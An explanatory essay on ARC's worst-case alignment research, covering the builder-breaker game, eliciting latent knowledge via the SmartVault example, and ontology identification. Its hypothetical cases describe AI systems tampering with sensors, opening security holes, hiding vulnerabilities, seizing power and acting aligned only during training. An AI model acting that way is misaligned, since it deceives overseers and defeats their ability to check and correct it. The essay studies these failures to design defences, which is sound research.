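# Counting Problem Reductions as Progress in Worst-Case Alignment Research

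## Worst-case alignment research and what it means to reduce a problem

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their developers and users want. Most alignment researchers work by experiment. They train a model, look for bad behaviour, change the training and look again. A smaller group works on worst-case alignment, mainly through theory. They look for training methods that would keep a powerful AI system aligned whatever it happened to learn, including in cases that may never arise. The best-known organisation in this area is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after running the language-model alignment team at OpenAI.

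Nobody has yet found such a method. Researchers usually report that they have reduced a hard problem to a smaller one. Some of their colleagues count this as progress, while others think it only renames the original difficulty.

### Why anyone would demand the worst case

Most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on what neural networks learn, how they behave on inputs unlike their training data, and how both change as developers scale the networks up. Nobody fully knows these facts, and Christiano wanted a method that would work however they turned out. A method meets his standard if nobody can tell a plausible story in which it produces "egregious misalignment", by which he means an AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it.

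Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that introduced many people to ARC's work, gave fear of a sudden breakdown as their main reason for focusing on the worst case. A strategy that works for AI at roughly human level might stop working soon afterwards and leave too little time to develop another. Any method that relies on people detecting an AI's deception could fail quickly once the AI surpasses them in the relevant fields. Researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was very close.

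Their second reason was convenience. A researcher who assumes the worst can work with very simple imagined cases and discard a bad idea in an afternoon, without waiting for an experiment. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the worst case is often radically easier to think about than realistic ones. Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the essay that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. The reason affects how to interpret a failure. A method that fails in the worst case is unsafe if that case is a real danger, but if the case is only convenient to think about, the failure is weak evidence about how the method would do in practice.

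### What "competitive" adds

The worst-case standard alone is easy to meet, because nobody can tell a story of disaster about a powerful AI that is never built, or about one so limited that people can check everything it does. Christiano therefore also requires a method to be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the same system without the safety measure. He calls that unprotected system the unaligned benchmark. The formal problem statement by Christiano and colleagues requires the finished system to run in about the same time as the benchmark and do the benchmark's task about as well. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that doubling the computation needed to train the benchmark would less than double the extra computation needed for safety.

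Christiano wants to remove the economic incentive to build AI systems that are effective but incomprehensible. If such systems are the cheapest way to get things done, that incentive will be strong, and someone may deploy one regardless of the risk.

The requirement rules out proposals that would otherwise look good. For example, Christiano and colleagues think it very plausible that a model able to break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more to train than one that only predicts the fold, as AlphaFold does. A safety method that needed such explanations for everything an AI had learned could fail the requirement on training cost alone.

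Not everyone who worries about AI accepts the requirement in this strict form. In an interview on Daniel Filan's alignment research podcast, Christiano said that some colleagues think aligned systems can acceptably be a little slower or dumber, because people do not want to destroy the world and will hold off on deploying the alternatives. Theory cannot settle this, because it is a claim about how companies and governments behave. If the colleagues are right, some methods that Christiano has discarded become viable again.

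### The builder-breaker method

ARC's procedure for finding a method that meets both demands is a game with two roles, which one researcher can play alone. Christiano and colleagues describe a round in five steps, here in a slightly more general form than theirs:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a description of how the AI and the world might be, in which the strategy could fail.
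3. The builder says what the AI ought to learn in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, and may demand more detail in order to find a contradiction in it.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for a new test case. If the breaker wins, the case is a counterexample, and the builder needs a new strategy.

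In a round of the game adapted from one of Christiano's examples, a company wants an AI to design a computing cluster. The builder proposes training a model to predict what the monitoring screens would show after any given plan, having people rate the predicted screens, and letting the AI search for the plan with the best rating. The breaker describes a case in which the predictive model understands computers far better than the raters do. The builder says that in that case the search ought to find the cluster that really runs fastest. The breaker answers with a different plan that the search could find. It changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no rater would recognise, and it includes an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmark results. The predicted screens look better than those of any honest design, so the raters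 choose this plan.

The builder can ask for more details, but if those details are consistent with each other and with what is known about the world, the strategy fails. Christiano said he did not know whether or when this kind of failure would happen. He thought it was pretty likely eventually, but the game only requires that it be possible.

The fifth step sometimes rules out a story. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. The story contradicted itself, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes that computer. He called the relief temporary, because the AI could still use a model that was coarser than atoms but unfamiliar to people, which brought back the original difficulty.

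Most rounds stay informal. Christiano described a typical story to Filan as a few lines of pseudo-code for what the network might be computing, a simple description of the world, and an assumption about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. One such assumption is that gradient descent finds the simplest program that achieves a given score. The players leave out details that do not affect who wins, but they must be able to supply them, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal expecting that somebody could formalise it. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once. If that is too hard, the builder adds details until the strategy is specific enough to attack.

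Christiano argues that a large, messy neural network will probably do some simple reasoning among much else, even though real networks do not work like a few lines of pseudo-code. He also says he knows of no alignment proposal that works because a network is complicated, so a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on the full mixture as well. This argument rests on the proposals he had seen, so a new one could undermine it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", but it makes research faster.

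Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, gives a more relaxed account of the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, treating it as cooperative. Both players are mapping the space of possible plans, and each takes responsibility for a different kind of mistake. A breaker who objects that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal is claiming only that training by reward cannot rule this out. One reader replied that the game still pushes people to condition on one speculative danger after another until they are working in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The reader's example was an AI that is first trained to imitate people and then rewarded for approaching a diamond. It may come to care about diamonds or about the reward, depending on details that researchers could test today. A breaker tends to conclude that simple reward training will not work, when the useful question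 is which settings would make it work.

Demski answered that the builder can make exactly that argument in step five. This is a good defence of his own version, where the builder need only claim that a plan will probably work, but a weaker defence of ARC's. Christiano and colleagues require a strategy to work in every possible case, however improbable, so a builder cannot win by showing that the bad outcome is rare. Losing the ARC game therefore means that a method is not guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker conclusion than that it would fail.

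### How the game is supposed to end

Christiano would count two outcomes as victories. In the first, the builder arrives at a precise, competitive proposal for which nobody can tell a failure story, despite trying hard. In the second, every proposal fails, and the failure stories share a simple hard case in which misalignment feels inevitable. The second outcome would be less good but still valuable, since it would help explain why alignment might be impossible in the worst case and what extra assumption about the world any working method would need.

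In 2021 he put the chance of the first outcome at 25–50%. He said he based this largely on optimistic intuitions, helped by his experience that problems in theoretical computer science tend to end either in a solution or in a clear picture of why there is none. He gave Filan a similar figure, about even odds. He also reported that sceptics expected "years of you going around in circles until eventually you give up". He thought that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether the work was going anywhere.

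Even the first outcome would leave work to do. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, but at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a hole in them. Experiments could still reveal problems that nobody had imagined. Somebody would also have to measure quantities that theory leaves open. For example, an argument might establish that the safe method's overhead relative to the benchmark is bounded, but it matters a great deal whether the bound is 1.01 times or 101 times. The method would then still need code, data and debugging. He guessed that investment in applied work would eventually exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude. He wanted both to go on in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

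### Where the work has ended instead

ARC has reached neither of Christiano's two outcomes. It has mostly produced narrower problems instead. Its researchers moved from alignment as a whole to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows about the world, and then to ontology identification, which means matching the parts of an AI's model of the world to human concepts. At each step, they argued that the smaller problem held much of the difficulty of the larger one.

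How much credit a reduction deserves depends on how the two problems are linked, and researchers often define that link loosely. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* has a diagram of problems and subproblems, joined by arrows that mean solving one "should help" solve the other. In some places solving any one subproblem would be enough, and in others researchers need to solve all of them. People use the word "reducing" for both cases, and also for a weaker relation in which even fully solving the small problem might not solve the large one.

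In the strict sense, which comes from mathematics, problem A reduces to problem B if any solution to B yields a solution to A. Once researchers have shown this, they can stop working on A directly and work only on B. In worst-case alignment, the method for turning a solution to B into a solution to A has to meet the same standard as everything else. It must work whatever the AI has learned, and it must add little overhead, or the combined method will not be competitive.

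A special case is a restricted version of the original problem. Here the guarantee runs the other way. A solution to A also solves B, because B is one of the situations A covers, but a solution to B may not help with the rest of A. Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification a special case of ELK.

A decomposition splits the problem into parts. Solving one part leaves the others unsolved, and someone must still show that the solutions fit together. Demski thinks alignment research is weak on this last point. The field has a familiar list of subproblems, such as stopping an AI from gaming its reward, but no specific plan for combining them, so a researcher who solves one cannot be confident that the solution will be part of the eventual answer. One commenter on his essay doubted that anyone has yet split alignment into even two parts that people could work on completely separately.

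### Multiplying by squaring

Ordinary arithmetic shows how far apart these senses can lie. Take the problem of multiplying any two numbers, and suppose a student can add, subtract and halve but cannot multiply. Squaring is a special case of multiplication, the case in which both numbers are the same. It looks like a small corner of the subject. But expanding the square of a sum gives

(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²

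and subtracting x² and y² from both sides and halving what is left gives

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

So a student who learns to square, which is a special case of multiplying, can multiply any two numbers. For 7 × 5, the sum is 12, the squares of 12, 7 and 5 are 144, 49 and 25, and (144 − 49 − 25) / 2 = 35. The method is also competitive in a loose sense, because every multiplication takes three squarings and a few easy steps, however large the numbers are.

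Multiplying by ten is also a special case, and in decimal notation it is much easier than squaring, since the student only has to write a zero at the end. General multiplication does not reduce to it, though it happens to help with some products, such as 7 × 5, which is half of 7 × 10. No fixed recipe built from adding, subtracting, halving and multiplying by ten can multiply two arbitrary numbers x and y. Any such recipe gives a result of the form ax + by + c, where a, b and c are constants fixed by the recipe. To get 0 × 0 right, c must be 0, and to get 1 × 1 right, a + b must be 1. The recipe then gives 2 for 2 × 2 instead of 4.

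Multiplying by ten can be part of a decomposition. Long multiplication splits 7 × 15 into 7 × 10 and 7 × 5, then adds 70 and 35 to get 105. A student who can only append zeros can solve the first part, but the remaining single-digit product involves almost everything that makes multiplication hard to learn.

Squaring and multiplying by ten both fix something that the original multiplication problem left free, but only squaring comes with a formula for recovering general products. A student who had never seen the formula could not tell that squaring was the better problem to work on, and might prefer multiplying by ten because progress on it is faster. Researchers who narrow an alignment problem are often in the same position. They have a restricted problem that they feel contains the hard part, but they don't yet know how to get from its solution to a solution of the original.

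### Four questions for any reduction

One way to sort the cases is to ask which problem's solution would yield a solution to the other. If solving the narrow problem would solve the broad one, the researchers have a reduction in the strict sense. If only the reverse holds, the narrow problem is a special case, and its value depends on someone finding a way to extend its solution to the broad problem.

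It also matters whether anyone has proved the step or only argued for it. The formula for squaring takes one line to check. Alignment researchers can rarely prove their steps, because terms such as "plausible story" have no exact definition, so most of their steps rest on argument. Some of these arguments describe, stage by stage, how a solution to the small problem would be used, while others amount to an experienced researcher's sense of where the difficulty lies.

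A reduction also leaves a remainder, the part of the original problem that lies outside the narrower one. A researcher can state the remainder openly and still not know how large it is. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were very uncertain whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Solving it would be a huge advance if the figure were 50%, but more like learning to append zeros if it were 5%.

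The last question, what became of the narrower problem, takes some years of hindsight to answer. Somebody may have solved it, shown that it was as hard as the original, or swapped it for another problem before either happened. Work on the narrow problem may also improve people's understanding of the broad one, even if neither is solved. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* claims that progress on a set of concrete technical problems brought more philosophical clarity about the big picture, which in turn led to more technical progress. Outsiders will find this kind of progress the hardest to check, because the people who report the clarity also chose the problems.

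## From aligning an AI to eliciting what it knows

ARC moved from alignment as a whole to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in the report that Christiano and colleagues published in December 2021. The knowledge is latent because the model has worked it out but its overseers cannot see it.

### A vault, a diamond and a camera

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (devices that can act on the room). Used in the right combination, the actuators can stop even very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

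The AI uses a model, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a possible sequence of actions, given what the camera has shown so far. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the developers train another model to imitate the ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

People can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated, so the raters can judge those only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a picture of a safe diamond, can produce the same video as one that stops the robber. It gets the same rating, so nothing steers the search away from it.

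The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to depend on it, because it may stop working once the plans are sophisticated enough and because it leaves people adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Asking where the diamond is

Their alternative starts from the fact that the predictor has to predict the video correctly even when someone has tampered with the camera. In one of their examples, a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must have accounted for the screen somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, although it outputs only a video.

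The proposal is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The raters ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The answer is yes for the plan that stops the robber and no for the plans that use a fake diamond or a doctored camera. The raters used to rate all three plans highly, but now they reject the two that cheat, without needing to know how the cheating works or ask about the AI's motives.

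Solving ELK means finding a way to train the reporter to answer honestly. The formal version requires that the model never give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another. To show that a training strategy fails, a breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowing, so they looked for signs of it, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the diamond's whereabouts and improves the model's predictions for that reason. They expected people to argue about borderline cases eventually, but every strategy they had examined failed in clear cases. The most obvious strategy, training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, may produce a reporter that says what a person watching the video would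 believe.

Other researchers now use the term somewhat differently. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define ELK as training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly. They formalize this with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's choices, its surroundings and its training feedback affect one another. They show that in certain circumstances developers can create an incentive for honest answers by giving correct feedback during training. This does not settle the SmartVault case, where raters cannot give correct feedback about tampering they cannot detect.

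*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a misaligned model that knows more than its overseer. Its example is a model that scans code for security holes and hides the ones it finds so that it can exploit them later. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts video and need not be withholding anything on purpose, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to train it to answer questions truthfully.

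### Which questions need answers

Christiano and colleagues worked only on what they called narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand, in situations where the right answer would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. The AI does not have to teach people new concepts or decide borderline cases. They thought there was a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

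Overseers need to know why a predicted future looks good. Suppose the predicted video shows people leading healthy, ordinary lives. The expected explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living, and working cameras recorded it. But the camera might be pointing at a film of people. The people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In these cases the video looks normal only because somebody worked hard to make it so. The reporter has to distinguish the expected explanation from all the others. It does not have to describe what happened instead, and may even attribute the video to chance.

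Two of their examples show where this duty stops. In both, somebody has put tiny machines in Bob's brain. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because a machine influenced one of his neurons. People have no detailed explanation of why anybody picks 7, so an AI asked why Bob said it can acceptably answer "chance". In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts. People would normally explain a correct answer like this by saying that Bob learned it at school, and an AI that gave this explanation would be unambiguously wrong.

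### Turning answers into a goal

An AI that can tell people whether they are safe still needs a goal. Asking it how good an action's consequences would be goes far beyond narrow elicitation, because judging the distant future may take ideas that nobody has yet, for example about whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues proposed a goal that leaves such judgements to people who will know more.

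The procedure begins with one person and the next 24 hours. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock the door tonight. For each choice, it predicts a world containing a version of the person as they will be tomorrow. The person uses the reporter to find out what has happened to each version. If the one in the locked-door world has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the person will probably prefer the one who has eaten. The person only says which future self they would rather trust with the next decision, without trying to work out the long-run effects of locking the door.

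The chosen self then picks a successor in the same way, and this repeats for a long time. These people do not exist yet, so the AI has to predict what each of them would choose. Anyone in the chain may also hand over to somebody wiser, or to a machine. If all goes well, the chain reaches people who understand enough to have sound opinions about the far future. The AI then ranks today's actions by how much it predicts the last person in the chain would like them.

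Christiano and colleagues think this requires an AI to foresee very little about the moral views of distant generations. The AI has to keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf and hold it until they have decided how to use it. Any reasonably competent AI could predict that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. A power-seeking AI would also have to reason about passing resources to later copies of itself, so Christiano and colleagues hope that following the chain of delegates will take an aligned AI little extra effort.

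In the online thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, someone writing for ARC describes a simpler use. ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers know everything the model knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings serve as the reward. If the model knows more, ELK supplies the facts the overseers need to rate the actions. When a reader asked about people who currently want to hurt others, the person from ARC replied that AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and that people should decide when and how AI takes part in that process.

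### Does alignment reduce to ELK?

Alignment reduces to ELK in the strict sense only if there is a recipe that turns any solution to ELK into a competitive method for aligning an AI. Christiano and colleagues did sketch a recipe. They imagined an AI called Cakey, whose developers train it to bake delicious cakes and which eventually seizes power in order to make everybody give its cakes top marks. They wanted to obtain Cakey's skills without creating Cakey:

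1. Search for instructions that would let people, with help from AI assistants, bake as well as Cakey would have.
2. Use ELK to interpret the instructions, which may be as opaque as a physics simulation, and find out what they imply about things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. Have the assisted people score predicted futures by something like the delegation procedure.
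4. Train a new AI on those scores.

They believed that much of the difficulty of this plan lay in ELK, though nobody had carried out the plan's steps and they acknowledged many potential problems in each. The search for instructions depends on imitative generalisation, a technique they considered more speculative than other ways of using AI assistants.

The scoring also rests on assumptions that a solution to ELK would not supply. They listed four:

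- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI pursues complex plans to gain influence.
- People are content for AI systems to do the basics and otherwise wait while humanity decides what it wants.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people taking part are basically reasonable.

An honest reporter cannot make any of these true. For example, if war between states armed with AI made it very expensive to keep people alive, the AI might answer every question correctly and still have no acceptable plan.

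Another difficulty is manipulation that leaves no visible trace. In one case from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible shows somebody a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Narrow elicitation will not flag the advertisement, because it treats clever influence that people cannot model as if it were random noise. Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing all the advertisements the person might equally well have seen. After almost all of them, the person would dislike the paperclip outcome, so the AI should not trust the one version of the person who likes it.

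The comparison can also mislead. Suppose people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, without obvious symptoms at first. An AI that averages over atmospheres would treat madness as the natural result of careful thought, so it also needs a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. To guard against the marketer, it would have to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem after someone solved narrow ELK.

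Other alignment researchers found a gap in the SmartVault case. Once a plan has permanently replaced the camera's feed, the real diamond no longer affects the video. An efficient predictor could stop tracking it and reuse that part of its model for the diamond in the false video. An honest reporter attached to this predictor might say that the diamond is in the vault after a robber has taken it. The raters could still ask whether anyone had tampered with the sensors. But the researchers also described a second case, in which the plan creates a smarter AI whose actions the predictor cannot foresee. The question about tampering might fail there too, and the raters would have to think of another.

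Even if the recipe worked as intended, it would produce a newly trained AI that might behave well in training and seek power afterwards. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this. They expected the techniques that solved ELK to help, because both problems require training to favour an honest model over another that scores equally well. But that depends on how ELK is solved, and a strict reduction must work with any solution, including one whose techniques are useless against a deceptive AI.

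So the step from alignment to ELK is an argued plan with gaps, most of which its proposers pointed out. The link in the other direction looks firmer, because an AI that was really trying to do what its operators wanted would presumably answer their questions honestly. A solution to alignment would therefore come close to solving ELK, which makes ELK resemble a special case of alignment. Christiano and colleagues called it "a narrow slice of the problem", and said that work on it would not begin with the complexity of human values, the nature of agency or the incentives of powerful optimisers. They expected some of these to come up later, and thought people would handle them better with a concrete situation to work from.

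### ELK as one box on a map

Many readers took ELK for a kind of lie detector. When one critic described it as a way to catch an AI starting to contemplate deception, a commenter who appears to work at ARC objected that overseers could not rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because it might not know. ARC was comfortable not understanding much of what its AI was "thinking", as long as it could get answers to the narrow questions needed to judge how good an action's consequences are.

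The commenter described ELK as an ingredient in outer alignment, which means giving an AI a goal that people would be happy for it to pursue. The critic was mainly worried about AI systems whose good behaviour breaks down as they become more capable. The commenter placed this worry roughly under inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained AI pursues that goal.

By 2024 ARC treated that worry as a separate problem called alignment robustness, which means that a system stays aligned on inputs unlike its training data. The standard example of failure is an AI that reasons about its training objective and acts aligned until it detects that it has left training. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, by ARC researcher Jacob Hilton, maps how ARC's research problems relate. At the top is alignment itself, which Hilton calls intent alignment. Most of ARC's research went into two problems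 below it, ELK and alignment robustness. Hilton wrote that ELK could help with robustness as well as with outer alignment, so he gave it a wider role than the commenter did.

Hilton warned that researchers need to solve every subproblem on some parts of the map and only one on others, and this distinction matters for ELK. If either subproblem were enough, a full solution to ELK would settle intent alignment and ARC could stop working on robustness. If both are necessary, a solution to ELK leaves robustness unsolved, except where the same techniques happen to carry over. The 2021 report's warning about the newly trained AI suggests that both are necessary. The recipe in that report also needed a procedure for scoring futures, which neither subproblem includes.

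### Aligned to what?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have worked less on this procedure than on any other part of the 2021 plan. Christiano and colleagues hoped to return to it in much more detail in later articles. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the agenda that ARC published in 2026, one researcher reports that ARC has recently spent "very little time" on the question "Aligned to what?", which he considers the most neglected part of its work.

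An answer would be a mathematically well-defined function that takes in a model's outputs, or states of the world, and scores how good they are. The function could be impractically slow to compute. Since no concise set of rules captures morality well, the best current plans defer both to the user's future self and to the model's guess about an idealised version of that self. The version the researcher finds most plausible is close to the 2021 proposal. In it, the AI is guided by the user's present preferences as it helps them stay safe and learn about the world, and it leaves the hard questions to their future self.

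This creates an incentive to cheat, because an AI could score well by influencing users until they approve of what it has done. The SmartVault has the same problem, with the camera in place of the user's judgement. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that people in one predicted world should judge another, so that manipulating the inhabitants of a world could not improve its score. The Alignment Research Center's account treats how to separate the judges from the world they judge as an open technical problem.

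The researcher suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to defer in either way. Nobody at ARC has worked out how, and he does not expect to be able to test such techniques for years. The research requires someone who understands both how ARC's methods would work and the wider field of alignment, and he thinks few people do. He hopes to learn enough to start on it seriously himself.

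## From eliciting knowledge to matching two world models

ARC narrowed the problem a second time in its 2021 report, most of which is about the smaller problem, ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things and categories that a person or machine uses to model the world. The task is to work out which parts of an AI's model correspond to which human concepts. ARC called this mapping the core difficulty when it announced the report. Christiano and colleagues arrived at this problem by playing the builder-breaker game with the SmartVault's reporter, proposing training strategies and finding a case where each one failed.

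### A world model made of nodes and arrows

To describe a failure, the breaker has to say how the predictor works inside. Christiano and colleagues assumed that it uses a Bayes net, a standard tool for reasoning about uncertain facts that depend on one another. A Bayes net is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. One node might be whether it rained last night and another whether the lawn is wet, with an arrow from rain to lawn because the lawn depends on the rain. For each node, the net stores the probability of each value given the values of the nodes that point to it. Someone who sees a wet lawn can then use these probabilities to raise their estimate that it rained, a process called inference.

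In the test case, some of the predictor's nodes stand for the first part of the video, the planned actions and the second part of the video. The others could stand for anything from the diamond's position to the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the first part of the video and the actions to their known values, works out how likely each combination of values for the remaining nodes is, and uses the result to predict the second part of the video. Any tampering that the predictor has accounted for is represented somewhere in the nodes.

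The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. They watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, infer the likely values of the nodes in their own net, and use the relevant nodes to answer questions.

Real people and real neural networks are far less tidy than this. Christiano and colleagues kept the simplification because, as noted earlier, a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on a messy mixture too. They had also tried other simple cases, including a predictor that makes deductions in formal logic, and found that much the same counterexamples applied.

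### The direct translator and the human simulator

The builder hopes that training will produce a direct translator, a reporter that calculates the values of the human's nodes from the predictor's nodes and answers from those values. Suppose a person has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond, then picks the person's option that covers its location. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, the translator gives that answer, whatever the camera shows.

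The breaker describes a human simulator that training could produce instead. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, and when it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough that the raters always know what happened. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that nobody can understand.

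The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an article about proposals from the public, compares the two reporters in two worlds that look identical on camera. If we add two worlds with visible tampering, the reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows:

| Where the diamond is | Can people see tampering? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training data |
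|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | "Yes" | "Yes" | Included |
| Safe | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | Included |
| Stolen | Yes | "No" | "No" | Included |
| Stolen | No | "No" | "Yes" | Missing |

In the second row, a robber might hold a photograph up to the lens until a guard takes it away. The reporters disagree only in the last row, and the training data cannot include that row because the raters would label it wrongly. Both reporters therefore score perfectly in training, and nobody knows which one gradient descent would find.

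If a few such cases got into the data with the raters' wrong answers, the simulator would match those labels and the translator would not, so these errors always favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They thought that careful raters, with AI critics pointing out possible mistakes, could reduce errors to something like one in a billion if necessary. They also expected that a training method that favoured the translator on perfect data would tolerate a small number of errors.

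Friedl and colleagues later proved a version of the breaker's point. If a grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some in another situation, a training method with no preference among agents that perform equally well may produce a simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer the grader would believe. If the grader does make mistakes in training, and an agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator. One of their examples is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI could be predicting either whether the code works or what the engineer would say, and the two differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

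The theorem shows that such a method can go wrong, not that it will. Real training methods favour some networks over others that score equally well. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the two reporters can be indistinguishable in training even when the AI's concepts match the developers'. A mismatch between concepts becomes important when the builder tries to fix the problem by improving the graders until they would not be wrong in any situation.

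### Improving the people who label the data

Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. In the simplest, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. The label comes from the operator, who knows about flaw 9, so a reporter that imitates this observer now gets the question wrong.

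The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which does the best inference it can using human concepts. Like an observer who checks all hundred flaws, it finds number 9. It gets the operator's tricks wrong only when the predictor has missed them too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the training data no longer favours the translator. The simulator fails later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The strategy handles tampering that people could have worked out given enough time, but not tampering that depends on knowledge they lack.

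The next strategy supplies that knowledge through AI assistants that help people read, run experiments and test hypotheses, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". Researchers have proposed several ways of training such assistants safely, including debate and iterated amplification, which rely on breaking a task into pieces small enough for people to check. Nobody knows whether these methods would work at scale, but Christiano and colleagues assumed they would, to see whether anything was still missing. An operator with such assistants could learn the fact about transistors, use it to tamper with the camera and label the result correctly.

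The breaker now replies that there is no particular reason why gradient descent and the assistants should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net because it made good predictions, while the assistants extend the human net only by steps that people understand. If explaining a fact takes far more computation than using it, a competitive method cannot explain every fact. A simulator that uses the best human-understandable net within the compute budget would then match every label and still miss tampering that relies on anything beyond that net.

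The builder could win this round by showing that assisted people can learn anything that gradient descent can, using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues did not see how anyone would show this, though they did not claim that it was false. If their counterexample is right, AI assistance reveals the hidden knowledge that people can acquire with the available resources, but the rest stays hidden.

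The third strategy, imitative generalisation, is meant to give people the efficiency of gradient descent. It trains a model to predict the forecasts a person with AI help would make after adopting a given change to their Bayes net. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. If this works, it closes the gap between science and gradient descent, because people end up with a net about as good as the predictor's for about the same computation.

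The breaker now describes a case in which the best net has no node that represents diamonds. The builder had hoped that the search would add nodes for transistors and keep familiar ones such as "diamond" and "robber". But the net that predicts best may discard the familiar nodes, or keep their names and change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net could forecast the video very well but could not tell from it whether anybody had stolen the diamond, so they could label only the video itself. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

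Christiano and colleagues wrote that this "does effectively bring us back to square one". People again have a Bayes net that makes excellent predictions, and they must work out how to use it to answer questions about things they care about. They do at least have the net to examine. Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code and a computer to run it on. Discovering the rules in that code might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. With the code running, people might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to themselves and their furniture, and the right match might be obvious once they found it.

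Christiano and colleagues wanted more than "might be obvious", so they tried to describe how people could recognise the right match for any net the breaker might propose. People would not need to carry out this procedure in practice, as long as it gave developers a way to score reporters in training.

### What ontology identification is

Christiano and colleagues define ontology identification as the special case of ELK in which the learned model performs inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human model, so the key challenge is to work out the correspondence. They use "inference" broadly enough to include deducing conclusions from premises in formal logic.

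Before ARC existed, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment organisation, had asked how an AI could keep a goal that people had defined in one model of the world after the AI moved to a different model. ARC's version of the problem is narrower. It requires only correct answers to plain questions, such as whether somebody has tampered with a sensor, and it concerns an AI trained by gradient descent.

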